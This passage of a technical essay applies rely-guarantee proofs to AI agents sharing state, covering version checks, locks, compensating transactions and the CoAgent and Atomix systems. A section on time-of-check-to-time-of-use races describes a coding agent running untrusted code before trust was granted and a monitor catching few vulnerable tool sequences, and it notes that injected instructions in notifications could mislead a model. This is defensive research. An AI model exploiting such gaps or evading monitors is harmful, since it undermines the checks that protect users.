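Any ∧ (b ≥ 0 ⇒ b′ ≥ 0),   Down   ⊢   {b ≥ 0}  program  {b ≥ 0}
Any,                      Down   ⊢   {true}   program  {true}
```

A step in Down never makes a non-negative balance negative, so each copy of this scaffold satisfies the rely condition of every other copy. Any number of copies can safely spend from one account while refund scripts add to it, whereas the original scaffold was unsafe with even two copies running.

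The judgement with *Any* matters when somebody breaks the rules. If the accountant takes the balance to −5, the test fails for every a ≥ 0, so the scaffold leaves the balance at −5. The scaffold's guarantee therefore holds whatever others do to the balance, and proofs about other programs can still use it.

In the run that ended at −20, the test 70 ≤ 50 now fails, so the first agent makes no payment, which the proof allows, and the balance stays at 50.

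Testing a ≤ b before the write, where a is the amount to spend and b is the current balance, prevents overspending but doesn't enforce any other condition the model relied on. Suppose the model chose to spend 70 because the prompt showed a balance of 100 and asked it to keep 25 in reserve. If another agent spends 20 during the model call, the test still passes because 70 ≤ 80, but only 10 is left after the write. The scaffold could test a ≤ b − 25 instead, but someone has to anticipate the need for it. A change to source code may depend on the old text in too many ways for anyone to write such a test.

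### Deriving the version check

A version check removes the need to specify which facts matter. It requires one of the five rely conditions for files, that the content changes only when the version rises. As before, *f* is the file's content and *v* is its version, and *c* and *u* are the scaffold's private copies of *f* and *v*.

| Step | What holds afterwards |
|---|---|
| read *v* and *f* together into *u* and *c* | u = v ∧ c = f |
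| a := model(c) | u ≤ v ∧ (u = v ⇒ c = f) |
| begin the atomic write and find v = u | c = f |
| f := a and v := v + 1, in the same atomic step | the new text replaced exactly the text that the model saw |

The assertion after the model call is the ceiling of the one before it, and it is stable, as shown in the section on rely conditions. If the final step finds v = u, the conditional half of the assertion gives c = f, the premise that could not be assumed after the model call. The proof can then continue as though the program had run alone. The write raises v, so it satisfies the rely condition of every other scaffold that uses the same check.

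In the budget program, an equal version restores r = b. The old test a ≤ r then implies a ≤ b, and the line of the sequential proof that failed in the first section is valid again. But the check rejects payments that would have been safe. Here the snapshot was 100 and the model returned 70:

| Changes during the model call | Balance at the write | With the test a ≤ b | With a version check |
|---|---|---|---|
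| none | 100 | pays | pays |
| a refund of 20 | 120 | pays | refuses |
| another agent spends 20 | 80 | pays | refuses |
| another agent spends 50 | 50 | refuses | refuses |
| another agent spends 50, then a refund of 50 | 100 | pays | refuses |

How many such refusals are unnecessary depends on what the agent does with the data. Khan took cases in which an agent had acted on an outdated value, ran the same prompt again with the current value, and recorded whether the agent's decision changed. It changed in all 43 cases for an agent that reviewed a document and in 18 of 33 for an engineer resolving a support ticket. For an editor who wrote a definition regardless of what was there before, it changed in none of 100. A version check would have stopped all three. (A language model judged whether two free-text answers amounted to different decisions. A person who coded 60 of the cases blind agreed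 with it on 59.)

Khan needs his assumption of deterministic generation only to infer that an agent that read an outdated value would have acted differently on the current one. The reruns measure how often that inference is right. His proofs do not use the assumption.

### Lost updates in released software

Letta, a system that gives agents persistent memory, lets several agents share one block of text, and its documentation warns that simultaneous edits can lose updates. Khan asked four agents to read a shared plan and append their next steps at the same time. Over six rounds, 18 of the 24 additions disappeared. A version check would have rejected the writes that silently overwrote earlier ones.

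Khan also reproduced a bug in ByteDance's agent application deer-flow that made the to-do list disappear when the agent finished. A later step had nothing to add to the list, so it returned "none". LangGraph, the framework deer-flow runs on, keeps the last value written by default, so "none" replaced the tasks. With a merge function that combines the old and new values, both test tasks survived. Khan proved for a small model of LangGraph's update rule that a merge that appends new values never loses a contribution.

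A version check would probably not have caught the deer-flow bug. The faulty step ran after the list was complete, so it could have had the current version and still erased the list. The fault was in the step's guarantee, which allowed it to empty a list that the rest of the program relied on only to grow. The merge function fixes this by turning each write into an addition. But the fix conflicted with another component that declared the same list with an incompatible type, and removing the merge function brought the bug back.

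Khan modelled version checks that use ETags, labels that a server sends with a piece of data and that a writer must return with any update. He proved that the version in his model only rises and that every write that changes the data comes from a writer that had read the current version. Microsoft's agent framework AutoGen adopted ETags in its work on saving agent state.

### When an equal version proves too little

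Many systems offer a value that resembles a version number but breaks the rely condition. The cases below are derived from that condition because there seems to be no published rely-guarantee treatment of them.

Modification times can be too coarse to serve as version numbers. Suppose a file system records them in whole seconds. The scaffold reads a file at 10:00:00.3, just after a formatter has saved it, and a colleague saves a correction at 10:00:00.8. The recorded time is still 10:00:00, so a minute later the version check succeeds and the agent overwrites the correction. The scaffold can prevent this by accepting a snapshot only if the file system's clock has moved past the file's timestamp. Any later save then gets a later time, unless the clock runs backwards or somebody restores an old timestamp, as backup tools often do.

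A content hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text, returns to its earlier value if someone edits a file and then undoes the edit. This does no harm to a write that depends only on the current text. Unless two different texts share a hash, an equal hash at the write implies c = f, and the proof needs no rely condition for the file. However, an equal hash does not show that the text stayed the same in between. Suppose an agent copies a database while a settings file contains `service: stopped`, and the hash of that file is the same before and after. Somebody may have started the service and stopped it again during the copying, leaving half-finished changes in the copy. A version number would reveal this because it would have risen twice.

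The difference between versions and hashes also matters when a scaffold builds a prompt from several files. If the scaffold reads all the files, then looks up every version again and finds none changed, each file kept the same content from when it was read until its version was checked. All the copies were therefore accurate at once between the last read and the first check. Matching hashes do not prove this, because one file could have changed and changed back while the scaffold was reading another.

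The atomic step has to compare the version of every file the answer depends on, including files the agent reads but does not write, which are easy to forget. In the first section's coding example, agent A read `utils.py` and wrote `main.py`. Nobody else touched `main.py`, so a check of its version would have passed, and the program would still have failed on its first import. The atomic step also needs a version for each list the agent has read. In the Kubernetes example, the new canary did not change the version of any item on the repair agent's list, but it would have raised a version number for the list itself.

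Checking every file's version before a write makes refusals common. If each of forty files has a 1% chance of changing during the model call, and the changes are independent, at least one changes in about 33% of calls.

The comparison and the write must be a single atomic step. If another writer can act between them, v = u is not stable, and the proof can assume only u ≤ v. Renaming a new file over an old one is not enough, because the rename is atomic but does not check what it replaces. The scaffold can instead store each version under its own name. To replace `page.17`, it writes the new text to a temporary file and then calls `link` to give that file the name `page.18`. The call fails if the name already exists. If nobody deletes or skips a number, the call succeeds exactly when 17 is still the latest version.

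### Checks outside the write

Security researchers call the gap between a check and the action that depends on it *time of check to time of use*, or TOCTOU. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found only two mainly about TOCTOU races. He gives the example of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, which in versions before 1.0.111 could run code from an untrusted project before the user had accepted the trust dialog.

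In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built TOCTOU-Bench, a benchmark for these races. They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a simulated environment with a bank, a chat service, travel bookings and an office workspace, and kept 66 after removing prompt-injection tasks and those with fewer than two tool calls. They labelled these by hand and judged 56 vulnerable, meaning that an early call read something that a later call assumed had not changed. In rely-guarantee terms, this labelling uses a rely condition that lets others change anything, so some of the 56 would be safe under a narrower condition, such as that an inbox only grows.

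They tested three defences with GPT-4o:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage separate checks reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor stopped sequences of tools that GPT-4o had marked as risky from their descriptions. It detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions, and 14% of those that the agent itself produced.
- Fusing two risky tools into one cut the time between them from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds on the chat tasks.

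With all three together, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight tasks to five. The 12% starting figure is hard to reconcile with 55 vulnerable plans out of 66, and a difference of three tasks is weak evidence anyway. The counts are also of sequences that a badly timed change could spoil, not of actual damage.

Lilienthal and Hong describe a fused tool as atomic, but in the combined test they measured 0.08 seconds between its two halves, enough time for another agent to perform eight tool actions at ten milliseconds each. Fusing removes the model's inference time from the gap, but a proof requires the storage system to perform both halves in one step.

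Even a perfect monitor cannot guarantee that a condition it checked still holds at the time of the write. Suppose the monitor sets a private flag *ok* if condition C holds. Immediately afterwards, *ok* implies C. Once other writers can act, *ok* implies only ⌈C⌉, because the shared state can change while the flag keeps its value. If C is a ≤ b and other writers may spend, ⌈C⌉ gives no useful bound on *a*. Checking after the write can detect a violation but cannot prevent it.

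A check can run after the write it was meant to protect. Khan found that LangGraph's standard component for tool calls starts all the calls from one model turn at the same time. He gave models a deployment task with simulated delays and five steps that had to happen in order. GPT-4o-mini requested several steps at once in all 30 of its turns. In 22 of those turns, the effects occurred in the wrong order, although the transcript listed them in the right order.

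### When a lock makes the whole block atomic

A lock offers another way to close the gap. If the scaffold holds it from the read to the write, and everyone else respects it, the balance cannot change during the model call. An earlier section warned against treating the whole budget program as one atomic step. Flanagan and Freund (2024), in *Mover Logic*, set out when a longer block may count as one. They combine rely-guarantee reasoning with a theory of *reduction* that Richard Lipton developed, which classifies steps by whether one can swap them with the steps of other threads:

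- A *right-mover* can trade places with another thread's next step without changing the final state.
- A *left-mover* can trade places with another thread's previous step.
- A *both-mover* can do either, and a *non-mover* neither.

A block counts as atomic if it consists of any number of right-movers, then at most one non-mover, then any number of left-movers. Both-movers may appear anywhere. Swapping then moves every foreign step to before the block starts or after it ends, so the block runs without interruption and the final state is the same.

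Flanagan and Freund do not discuss model calls, but their rules apply directly to the budget program if the call changes only private data.

| Step | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| take the lock | right-mover | nobody else can change the lock until its holder releases it |
| r := b | both-mover | nobody else uses *b* while this scaffold holds the lock |
| a := model(r) | both-mover | *r* and *a* are private |
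| if a ≤ r then b := b − a | both-mover | nobody else uses *b* while this scaffold holds the lock |
| release the lock | left-mover | nobody else could have changed the lock just before |

The block fits the pattern, so the six-line sequential proof from the first section applies to it unchanged. The length of the model call doesn't matter, because a step on private data commutes with any number of steps by other agents.

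The scaffold must hold the lock during the call. If it takes and releases the lock for each tool call, a release (a left-mover) comes before the next acquisition (a right-mover), which breaks the pattern. Flanagan and Freund require a *yield* at such a point, a mark in the program where other threads may interfere. Assertions need to be stable only at yields.

Locks also simplify specifications. A tool that adds *d* to the balance under a lock can promise b = old(b) + d, with no rely condition and no ceilings, regardless of which other writers run alongside its caller. Each caller then stabilizes the result at its own yields. The guarantee applies to the locked block as a whole, so an agent may temporarily break an invariant inside it. For example, an agent can rename a function in `utils.py`, update `main.py` two model calls later, and still guarantee that the program always works. This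 requires whoever builds or runs the program to take the lock first.

### Writers who ignore the lock

A lock protects shared state only if every writer takes it. In mover logic, access to a variable declared as lock-protected is a both-mover if the thread holds the lock. Any other access is an error, and a program that contains one fails verification. But an accountant who edits the balance from a console is outside the program, so verification doesn't cover her edits. Suppose an agent takes the lock and reads a balance of 100, and she then lowers it to 50. The agent's read can no longer be swapped with her edit, because reading after it would have given 50. When the agent subtracts 70, the balance becomes −20, even though the lock worked correctly.

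Flanagan and Freund also describe variables that can be read without the lock but written only with it. Writing such a variable is a non-mover, because someone may be reading it at that moment. The budget block still fits the pattern because it writes *b* only once, so the accountant can check the balance at any time without the lock. If an agent changes two such files in one block, the block does not fit, because a reader could see the first change without the second.

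If a lock may expire during a long model call, one remedy is to number each acquisition and have the storage system refuse any write that carries an old number. This is a version check on the lock. If the number has not changed since the read, nobody else has held the lock, so the data it protects is unchanged and a single comparison replaces a separate check on each item.

Mover logic also requires that nothing in a block wait or loop after the block's *commit*, which is its first non-mover or left-mover. Flanagan and Freund illustrate this with a thread that sets x to 1 and then loops forever. Other threads can see the 1, but the block never ends, so its effect never becomes part of the guarantee. An agent that posts "deployment started" to a channel that others read freely, and then waits for its model, has the same problem if the model never answers. The scaffold should call the model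 first and post afterwards.

### What prevention cost in Khan's experiments

Khan wrote and verified three ways of protecting a shared store. The first locks the data before the read. The second lets each operation run and checks at the end whether its data have changed. The third, the default form of snapshot isolation, does the same but checks only operations that write. Using Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, Khan proved that the first two never let an operation finish if another agent has changed any data since the operation read it, even if the operation writes nothing. For the third, the proof covers only workloads in which every operation writes. He also proved that the Rust code matches the verified models, assuming the standard library's locks work as specified.

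He then ran three tasks with GPT-4o, with 100 sessions for each combination. The figures are the percentages of sessions in which at least one operation was based on an outdated read.

| Task | No protection | Locking | Default snapshot isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| an editor and a reviewer share a document | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| a planner finishes before an executor starts | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| three agents pass on a support ticket | 33% | 0% | 3% |

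These figures are close to the 100%, 1% and 35% in his earlier unprotected run. The top figure is a result of the test design, which made both agents read the document before either wrote. The 3% came from an agent that read the ticket but wrote nothing, the gap described in the section on isolation levels. In a separate test modelled on published framework examples, agents read outdated data in none of 500 sessions without shared data and in 90 of 100 with a shared workspace.

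The zeros in the table do not account for lost work. In the document task, both forms of protection prevented stale reviews by discarding the reviewer's contribution in every session.

It also complicates the cost figures, since discarded work that nobody repeats adds no cost. Khan could not distinguish any added cost from checking at the end from the variation between sessions, though a comparison of matched sessions showed about 8% more tokens on the planning task. Locking raised the cost of the ticket task by 62% with GPT-4o and by 124% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and made little difference elsewhere. A further experiment, with GPT-4o-mini, did count repeated work, and the extra tokens rose linearly with the share of attempts that failed, at roughly one additional generation per failure. This seems his most useful cost result, because a team can measure its own failure rate and estimate the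 added cost.

### Retries that never succeed

When a version check fails, the obvious response is to reread the state, call the model again and retry the write. Flanagan and Freund's rules cover such retry loops, which are common in data structures without locks. In their example, a thread reads the top of a shared stack, prepares a new one, and stores it only if the top has not changed since. Failed attempts change nothing, so they are both-movers, and the successful store is the only non-mover, so the whole loop counts as one atomic action.

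An agent's retry loop also qualifies, but only if its failed attempts change nothing except private data. If the agent emails a customer before every attempt, the failed attempts are no longer harmless.

The proof covers only loops that finish. If a model call takes a minute and a script saves the file every thirty seconds, every attempt fails, and the agent retries forever without violating its specification. If the saves instead come at random, averaging three a minute, an attempt succeeds about 5% of the time, and the agent needs about twenty calls on average. Each failure means that another write succeeded, so agents using the same check cannot all be stuck at once. But faster writers keep blocking a slow agent. A formatter that saves identical text under a new version number blocks it just as a real edit would.

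A lock held during the call stops the script from interfering, but the agent may never get the lock. The holder's model may hang, or two agents may each hold a lock that the other needs. Flanagan and Freund prove that a verified program never fails an assertion, but a program that waits forever also meets that guarantee. Khan likewise leaves open whether operations in his verified stores eventually complete.

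A private counter can at least end the retry loop. If the scaffold stops after five attempts, for example, its postcondition becomes "either the write succeeded, or this agent changed nothing". In the second case, the operator has still paid for five answers, each based on a version of the file that another writer has since replaced.

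## Repairing the work after a conflicting write

A version check discards the model's answer whenever another writer has changed the file, even if the change doesn't affect the answer. The alternative is to let every agent write without waiting, notify it when another writer changes data it has read, and repair any resulting errors. Lyu and colleagues built CoAgent on this idea. The approach requires a way to undo writes that have already taken effect, and a model that can identify which of its earlier steps a change has invalidated.

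### Undoing a write that others have built on

A database normally undoes an unfinished transaction by restoring the old values, and it keeps other transactions from reading the new values until the transaction ends. Blocking those reads is impractical when the work lasts hours. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) splits a long transaction into a sequence of short ones and lets other transactions run between them. If the sequence cannot finish, the system runs *compensating transactions* to make up for the steps already taken.

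Compensating for a write reverses its effect and keeps later changes, whereas restoring the old data erases them. Suppose an agent spends 30 from a balance of 100, a script then credits a refund of 20, and an operator cancels the agent's payment. Adding 30 back to the current balance of 90 gives the correct total of 120, while restoring the old balance of 100 would lose the refund.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested ways to undo an agent's changes in real tools. Restoring a whole file from a saved copy erased a colleague's later edit every time. In Git, the documented command for undoing the agent's commit removed a colleague's newer commit instead and left the agent's in place. A validated write is a safer way to undo a change. When they reversed a database update only if the row still held the agent's value, the reversal did not overwrite later changes to that row.

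Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, ask when compensation removes all of a transaction's effects. They call an execution *sound* if the other transactions could have reached the same final state without the cancelled one. This holds whenever every step of the compensation commutes with every step of the transactions that read the cancelled one's data. For example, two deposits commute, but a deposit does not commute with a payment that first checks the balance.

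Korth and colleagues give an example of an unsound execution that they consider acceptable. Customers have reserved 95 of a flight's 100 seats. One customer reserves the last 5, the airline turns away another who wants 3, and the first then cancels. The flight is back to 95 reservations, but without the first customer it would have had 98. The same can happen in a budget scaffold, because when one agent's payment is cancelled, another payment that the tool layer refused in the meantime stays refused.

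In a rely-guarantee proof, an inverse is another write, so the writer's guarantee must allow it. None of these sources puts it this way, but it follows from the definitions. For example, a refund script satisfies Up, under which the balance never falls, only if nobody can cancel a refund. Cancelling a refund of 50 lowers the balance, and takes it below 0 if an agent has already spent the money. The inverse could test the balance first, but then it might fail, and Korth and colleagues require a compensating transaction to finish once the system has decided to run it.

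### How CoAgent orders the writes

CoAgent gives each agent a rank at launch. The agents run at the same time, but the final result should be the same as if they had run one after another in order of rank. For each object, such as a file or a database row, CoAgent keeps a list of the writes in rank order, regardless of when they arrived. The protocol, called Monotonic Trajectory Pre-Order, has four parts:

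1. **Filtered reads.** An agent sees only the effects of writes by agents of its own rank or lower. If a higher-ranked agent has already changed the object, CoAgent answers from a saved copy or an earlier recorded result. If it has neither, it undoes the higher-ranked writes and tells the agents that made them, which decide whether to retry.
2. **Immediate writes.** A write changes the real object at once.
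3. **Notifications.** When an agent writes to an object that a higher-ranked agent has read, CoAgent puts the new value into the higher-ranked agent's context before its next model call. The model can then keep, change or withdraw its own work.
4. **Reordering.** If a write arrives after a higher-ranked write to the same object, CoAgent undoes the higher-ranked write, applies the late one, and reapplies the other. If the higher-ranked write sets a value without regard to the old one, CoAgent only records the late write, because the result would be the same.

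Notifications go only from lower-ranked to higher-ranked agents. Lyu and colleagues explain why with an example in which one agent sets *x* to half of *y* and another sets *y* to half of *x*. If each agent is notified of the other's writes, every correction causes another and the halving never ends. With ranks, the first agent halves once, the second corrects its result once, and both stop.

Undoing a write also takes preparation, because a deleted database cannot be restored unless its contents were saved first. Each CoAgent tool therefore has a step that saves the data needed to reverse a change, a step that makes the change, and a script that reverses it. CoAgent discards the saved data when the agent commits, after which it cannot undo that agent's writes.

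These rules apply to the budget example if the payments are entries in an internal ledger, which CoAgent can reverse. Let the first agent, which spends 70, have rank 1, and the second, which spends 50, have rank 2.

| Event | Balance |
|---|---|
| The first agent reads the balance and its model call begins | 100 |
| The second agent spends 50 | 50 |
| The first agent's model returns 70, and CoAgent undoes the payment of 50 | 100 |
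| CoAgent applies the payment of 70 | 30 |
| CoAgent tries to reapply the payment of 50 | −20, or 30 if the tool tests a ≤ b |
| The second agent learns of the change and withdraws its payment | 30 |

The first agent's payment goes through, whereas a version check would have rejected it. But if the payment tool subtracts the amount without checking the balance, the account is overdrawn until the second agent's model reacts.

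### Results on ten contended workloads

Lyu and colleagues took five tasks from WorkBench, a simulated office, and five from AIOpsLab, which uses a live Kubernetes cluster. For each task they wrote a second one that would conflict with it, and ran the pair ten times under each method with the model DeepSeek v4 flash. A run passed if its result matched that of running the two tasks one after the other, in either order. The speeds and token counts below are relative to running the agents one after another.

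| Method | Speed | Token cost | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | about 1.5× | about 1× | only 13% of trials passed |
| Locking | 1.04× | higher than serial | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Optimistic retry | 0.93× | 1.83× | 0.95 aborts per trial |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | 1.15× | correctness about 5% below serial |

Both agents began by reading widely, which led to the deadlocks under locking and the aborts under optimistic retry, where an agent restarts if anything it has read has changed. In the canary case, the agent that CoAgent notified corrected only the image and finished the repair 6.4 seconds after the conflicting write. Aborting and redoing the task took about 29 seconds.

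These figures come from pairs of agents given tasks designed to conflict. Retry would perform much better where conflicts are rare, because it adds little overhead when nothing has changed. The experiment does support the narrower claim that repair saves work when two agents conflict and most of what they have done is still usable.

### The assumption about the model's judgement

Lyu and colleagues sketch a proof that the result is serializable once every agent has finished and no notification is waiting. They assume three things about each agent:

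- if it runs alone from a suitable starting state, it completes its task;
- it acts only through registered tools, touches only the objects they declare, and takes in each notification before its next action;
- when notified, it recognizes whether the change affects its plan, and corrects exactly the operations that depended on the old value.

The proof compares the actual run with an imaginary one in which every read returns the right value the first time. In the imaginary run, all dependencies point from lower to higher ranks, so they cannot form a cycle, and the run is equivalent to a serial one. But the two runs match only if notified agents correct their work properly, which is the last assumption on the list.

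With that assumption, the proof can no longer let the model return an arbitrary value. A proof that covers every possible answer must cover a model that replies "no change needed" to every notification. Suppose the repair agent has the lower rank, and the canary agent's model copies the first image it reads and then ignores all notifications. The canary agent satisfies the first two assumptions, because it does its job correctly when run alone and never touches an undeclared object. Yet the canary keeps the faulty image, which could not happen if the two agents ran in rank order.

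In the experiment, the model misjudged whether a notification mattered in five of 100 trials, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to do better, which seems likely, but a universal claim holds only if the error rate is zero. If each of twenty conflicts carried an independent 5% risk of misjudgement, the model would misjudge at least one about 64% of the time. Errors may not be independent or accidental, because a notification carries data written by one agent into another's prompt, and a malicious instruction in that data could cause the misjudgement.

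The inverses can also depend on a model. Where no suitable tools exist, a separate language-model agent in CoAgent, the ToolSmith, writes them, including their lists of objects and their inverses. Over 71 tasks it produced 25 tools, and all 12 that made changes had an executable inverse. A person could review those 12 inverses before relying on them, which isn't possible with a model's judgment of each new conflict.

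Working out the details of an inverse after something has failed is riskier than doing so beforehand. *SagaLLM* (2025), a multi-agent planning system, keeps each step's inputs and outputs so it can compensate for the step later. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM still prompts a language model to find the inputs for the compensating tool calls. If the model hallucinates a booking number, the call could cancel somebody else's booking.

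### What can be proved without trusting the judgement

Suppose the tools declare their objects correctly and the inverses work, but the model may respond to a notification in any way. Three claims survive:

- when everything has settled, each object is in the state that its recorded writes produce in rank order;
- no agent commits before receiving the notifications that are waiting for it;
- any condition that the tools enforce on every write still holds, including when CoAgent undoes or reapplies one.

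The first claim covers only the order of the writes. It would hold even for a canary with the faulty image, because the agent did write that image. The last claim protects the budget. If every payment tests a ≤ b and no inverse can take the balance below 0, then b ≥ 0 throughout, however bad the models' decisions are.

Such a proof must treat CoAgent itself as a writer. After the second agent spends 50, "my payment has gone through" is not stable, because CoAgent may undo the payment to make room for one from a lower-ranked agent. It becomes stable only when no lower-ranked agent can still write to the balance. If the agent reports the payment to a customer before then, CoAgent may still reverse it.

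A scaffold can still use the model's judgement to save work. The model decides which parts of its plan to redo, and a validated write then checks the condition the proof depends on. A poor judgement can cause a refused write but not an overdraft. If no short test covers what matters, the scaffold must either trust the model's repair or fall back on a version check.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides whether to commit or abort work without consulting the model. The system groups calls that must succeed or fail together and records what they read and change. A group commits only when no earlier work on the same objects can still arrive, and it aborts if another agent's commit has made one of its reads out of date. This is compatible with an arbitrary return value, but it depends on people describing the tools correctly. When the experimenters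 deliberately made the lists of affected objects too narrow, invariants failed in 66 of 200 cases.

### Messages, payments and other effects without an inverse

An agent cannot unsend an email, and a refund does not always undo a payment, since the recipient may already have acted on the payment. CoAgent requires whoever registers a tool whose effects cannot be undone to mark it as unrecoverable. It then refuses an agent's calls to that tool until every lower-ranked agent has committed, so the last of ten agents may have to wait for the other nine before sending a message.

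Mohammadi and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of waiting on a workflow that sends an email. They made the workflow fail in five ways, such as through a broken tool or an outdated read. When the system relied on compensation alone, it sent 400 of the 500 emails that should not have gone out. When Atomix held emails until commit, it sent none of those 500 and still delivered all 500 emails in the runs that should have succeeded. When the researchers mislabeled the email tool, so that Atomix did not hold its calls, 300 of the 500 unwanted emails were sent.

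Holding a call has limits. Atomix tells the agent only that the call is queued, so an agent that needs a reply or a payment's confirmation number cannot continue. If a group contains both a payment and an email, the payment may succeed and the email fail. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no layer above the tools can prevent this unless the outside services take part in a shared commit procedure. Under CoAgent, waiting also doesn't help if the model has wrongly dismissed a notification, because the held email still goes out with the wrong contents.

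A designer can at least settle these questions before an agent runs. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) classifies actions as compensable, partly compensable or not compensable, and requires explicit authorization for the last kind. A proof can also exclude external calls from its scope. *Agent libOS* (2026) notes that one proof about replaying workflows after a failure does this. Most agent research lacks even a rollback mechanism, which the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found in only 27 of 435 works.

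### States that others see before the repair

Even a perfect inverse operation cannot undo a disclosure. Waghmare and Sufi require three things for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. If an agent makes a confidential file public for a minute and someone opens it in that time, restoring the old permissions does not meet the third requirement.

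CoAgent's filtered reads protect only agents that read through CoAgent. An accountant at a database console sees the balance go from 100 to 50, back to 100, and then to 30. If she approves an invoice for 90 when the balance returns to 100, she gets no notification when it falls to 30. Atomix has the same limit when it books a hotel room immediately and may cancel later, because the hotel sees the booking before any cancellation.

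In a rely-guarantee proof, a guarantee restricts every step, but CoAgent's serializability result describes only the settled state. Both agents in the budget run only spend, but undoing the payment of 50 raises the balance, which violates Down, the condition that the balance never rises. Another program that relies on Down could fail at that moment, even though the final balance is the same as after a serial run. That program's rely condition has to include the undo steps, which widens it to Down ∪ Up.

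## Where rely conditions are too weak to prove anything

A rely condition widened to Down ∪ Up is true of the writers but too weak to prove the original budget program correct. Up alone would be strong enough, but it becomes false as soon as somebody cancels a refund.

If R is too weak, the proof gets stuck at an assertion that some permitted step can break, and a checker can point to the step. A false R is more dangerous because the proof goes through, and nothing in it reveals that the accountant withdraws money on Fridays. It is also tempting, since anyone stuck with a weak R can finish the proof by removing an awkward change from the list of those R permits.

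### Writers who may change anything

At the weak extreme, others may change the shared state in any way, as long as they leave the scaffold's private variables alone. This extends the condition *Any* from the balance to everything shared. The only stable assertions about shared state are then "true" and "false". The proof uses nothing but the definition of stability:

1. Let p be a stable assertion that mentions only shared state, and suppose that it holds in at least one state, s.
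2. Take any other shared state t. *Any* permits the step from s to t, so p holds in t as well.
3. Since t could be any state, p holds in all of them, which makes it equivalent to "true". If p holds in no state to begin with, it is equivalent to "false".

The same argument applies to assertions that also mention private variables, such as r ≤ b. For any fixed private values, a stable assertion must hold in every shared state or in none, so it is equivalent to an assertion about private state alone.

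A rely condition can look restrictive and still be this weak. Suppose others may change the balance by at most 1 at a time, in either direction. Some series of steps still leads from any balance to any other, and the proof has to account for the whole series, not just a single step. A quick test before attempting a proof is to look for two shared states such that the other writers can never get from the first to the second. If no such pair exists, every stable assertion about the shared state is trivial. If one does, the assertion "others can reach the current state from the first state" is stable and rules out the second.

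### What the scaffold still controls

Under *Any*, the scaffold keeps its private facts, such as 0 ≤ a ≤ r, and facts about the past. Nemati and Dam's logic expresses past facts with the operator **Sometime**, which means that a claim held at some moment up to now.

In *Proving Correctness of Highly-Concurrent Linearisable Objects*, Vafeiadis, Herlihy and colleagues (2006) treat an object as private until it is published. At first, only the thread that creates the object can use it, so rely and guarantee conditions don't mention it. Once the thread stores a reference to the object in a shared location, the object is public and the proof must account for other threads' steps. Similarly, other agents can't change a report that an agent drafts in its scaffold's memory until the agent posts it.

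The scaffold also controls its own atomic steps, so with a validated write it never takes a non-negative balance below 0, even under *Any*. That guarantee does not make b ≥ 0 a global invariant, because Nemati and Dam require an invariant to hold at the start and every thread to preserve it. With ten writers, the scaffold's guarantee meets only one of the ten preservation obligations. Under *Any*, another writer can set the balance to −5 at any time, and no code in the scaffold can prevent it.

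The guarantee still has some use. If the balance starts at 0 or more and later turns out to be negative, another writer made it negative, which narrows the search after an incident. If the other nine writers later give the same guarantee, the invariant follows without any change to this scaffold's proof. The validated write can also copy the balance it found into a private variable *o*. Then a ≤ o stays true, and the scaffold can report that the account covered the payment when it went out, though not that the account is in credit now.

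### Two agents and one counter

A rely condition far stronger than *Any* can still omit a fact the proof needs. Suppose two agents each close one support ticket and then atomically add 1 to a shared counter *x* that starts at 0. The counter ends at 2, but Wickerson uses the same program to show that a straightforward rely-guarantee proof does not establish this.

Each agent guarantees that it changes *x* only by adding 1, so each must rely on the other doing no more than that. No assertion that gives *x* a particular value is stable under this rely condition; only lower bounds on *x* are.

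| | Before the addition | After the addition |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | x ≥ 0 | x ≥ 1 |
| Second agent | x ≥ 0 | x ≥ 1 |
| Both, by the parallel rule | x = 0, weakened to x ≥ 0 | x ≥ 1 |

The two postconditions are the same assertion, so combining them adds nothing. Wickerson also tries the proof with an invariant in place of a relation and proves only x ≥ 0. An invariant must hold both before and after each addition, so it cannot show whether the addition has happened.

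The relation x′ = x + 1 describes each addition exactly, but it doesn't limit how many there are. Hayes (2016), in *Generalised rely-guarantee concurrency*, compares this with a description of the whole process. If g is a relation, the process

```
(steps that change nothing)  one step in g  (steps that change nothing)
```

takes a step in g exactly once. The nearest relation is "g or no change", which permits steps in g any number of times. He gives a second case, in which the environment obeys one relation for a while and then switches to another for good. People might edit a document freely until a deadline, for example, and only add comments afterwards. The nearest relation is the union of the two, under which the editing never has to stop.

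Hayes therefore replaces the rely relation with a process. His *rely quotient* of a specification c by a process i is a specification for a program that achieves c when it runs alongside i. It behaves somewhat like division rounded up, where multiplying the result by the divisor gives at least the original number. Jones's relations are a special case, so laws proved for processes apply to them too. However, someone must now describe the environment with something close to a small program. For the deadline, a flag in the shared state is simpler. If the document has a field *frozen*, the relation "if *frozen* is set, it stays set and the text stays the same" expresses the switch.

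### Counting each agent's additions

The usual repair for the counter is to add auxiliary variables. Wickerson gives each thread a flag that records whether it has made its addition. Counters work in the same way and also cover agents that add more than once. Let n₁ and n₂ start at 0:

```
first agent:     atomically   x := x + 1;  n₁ := n₁ + 1
second agent:    atomically   x := x + 1;  n₂ := n₂ + 1
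```

The first agent relies on others to leave n₁ unchanged and to preserve x = n₁ + n₂. The second relies on others to leave n₂ unchanged and to preserve the same equation. Each agent's step satisfies the other's rely condition.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | x = n₁ + n₂ ∧ n₁ = 0 | x = n₁ + n₂ ∧ n₁ = 1 |
| Second agent | x = n₁ + n₂ ∧ n₂ = 0 | x = n₁ + n₂ ∧ n₂ = 1 |

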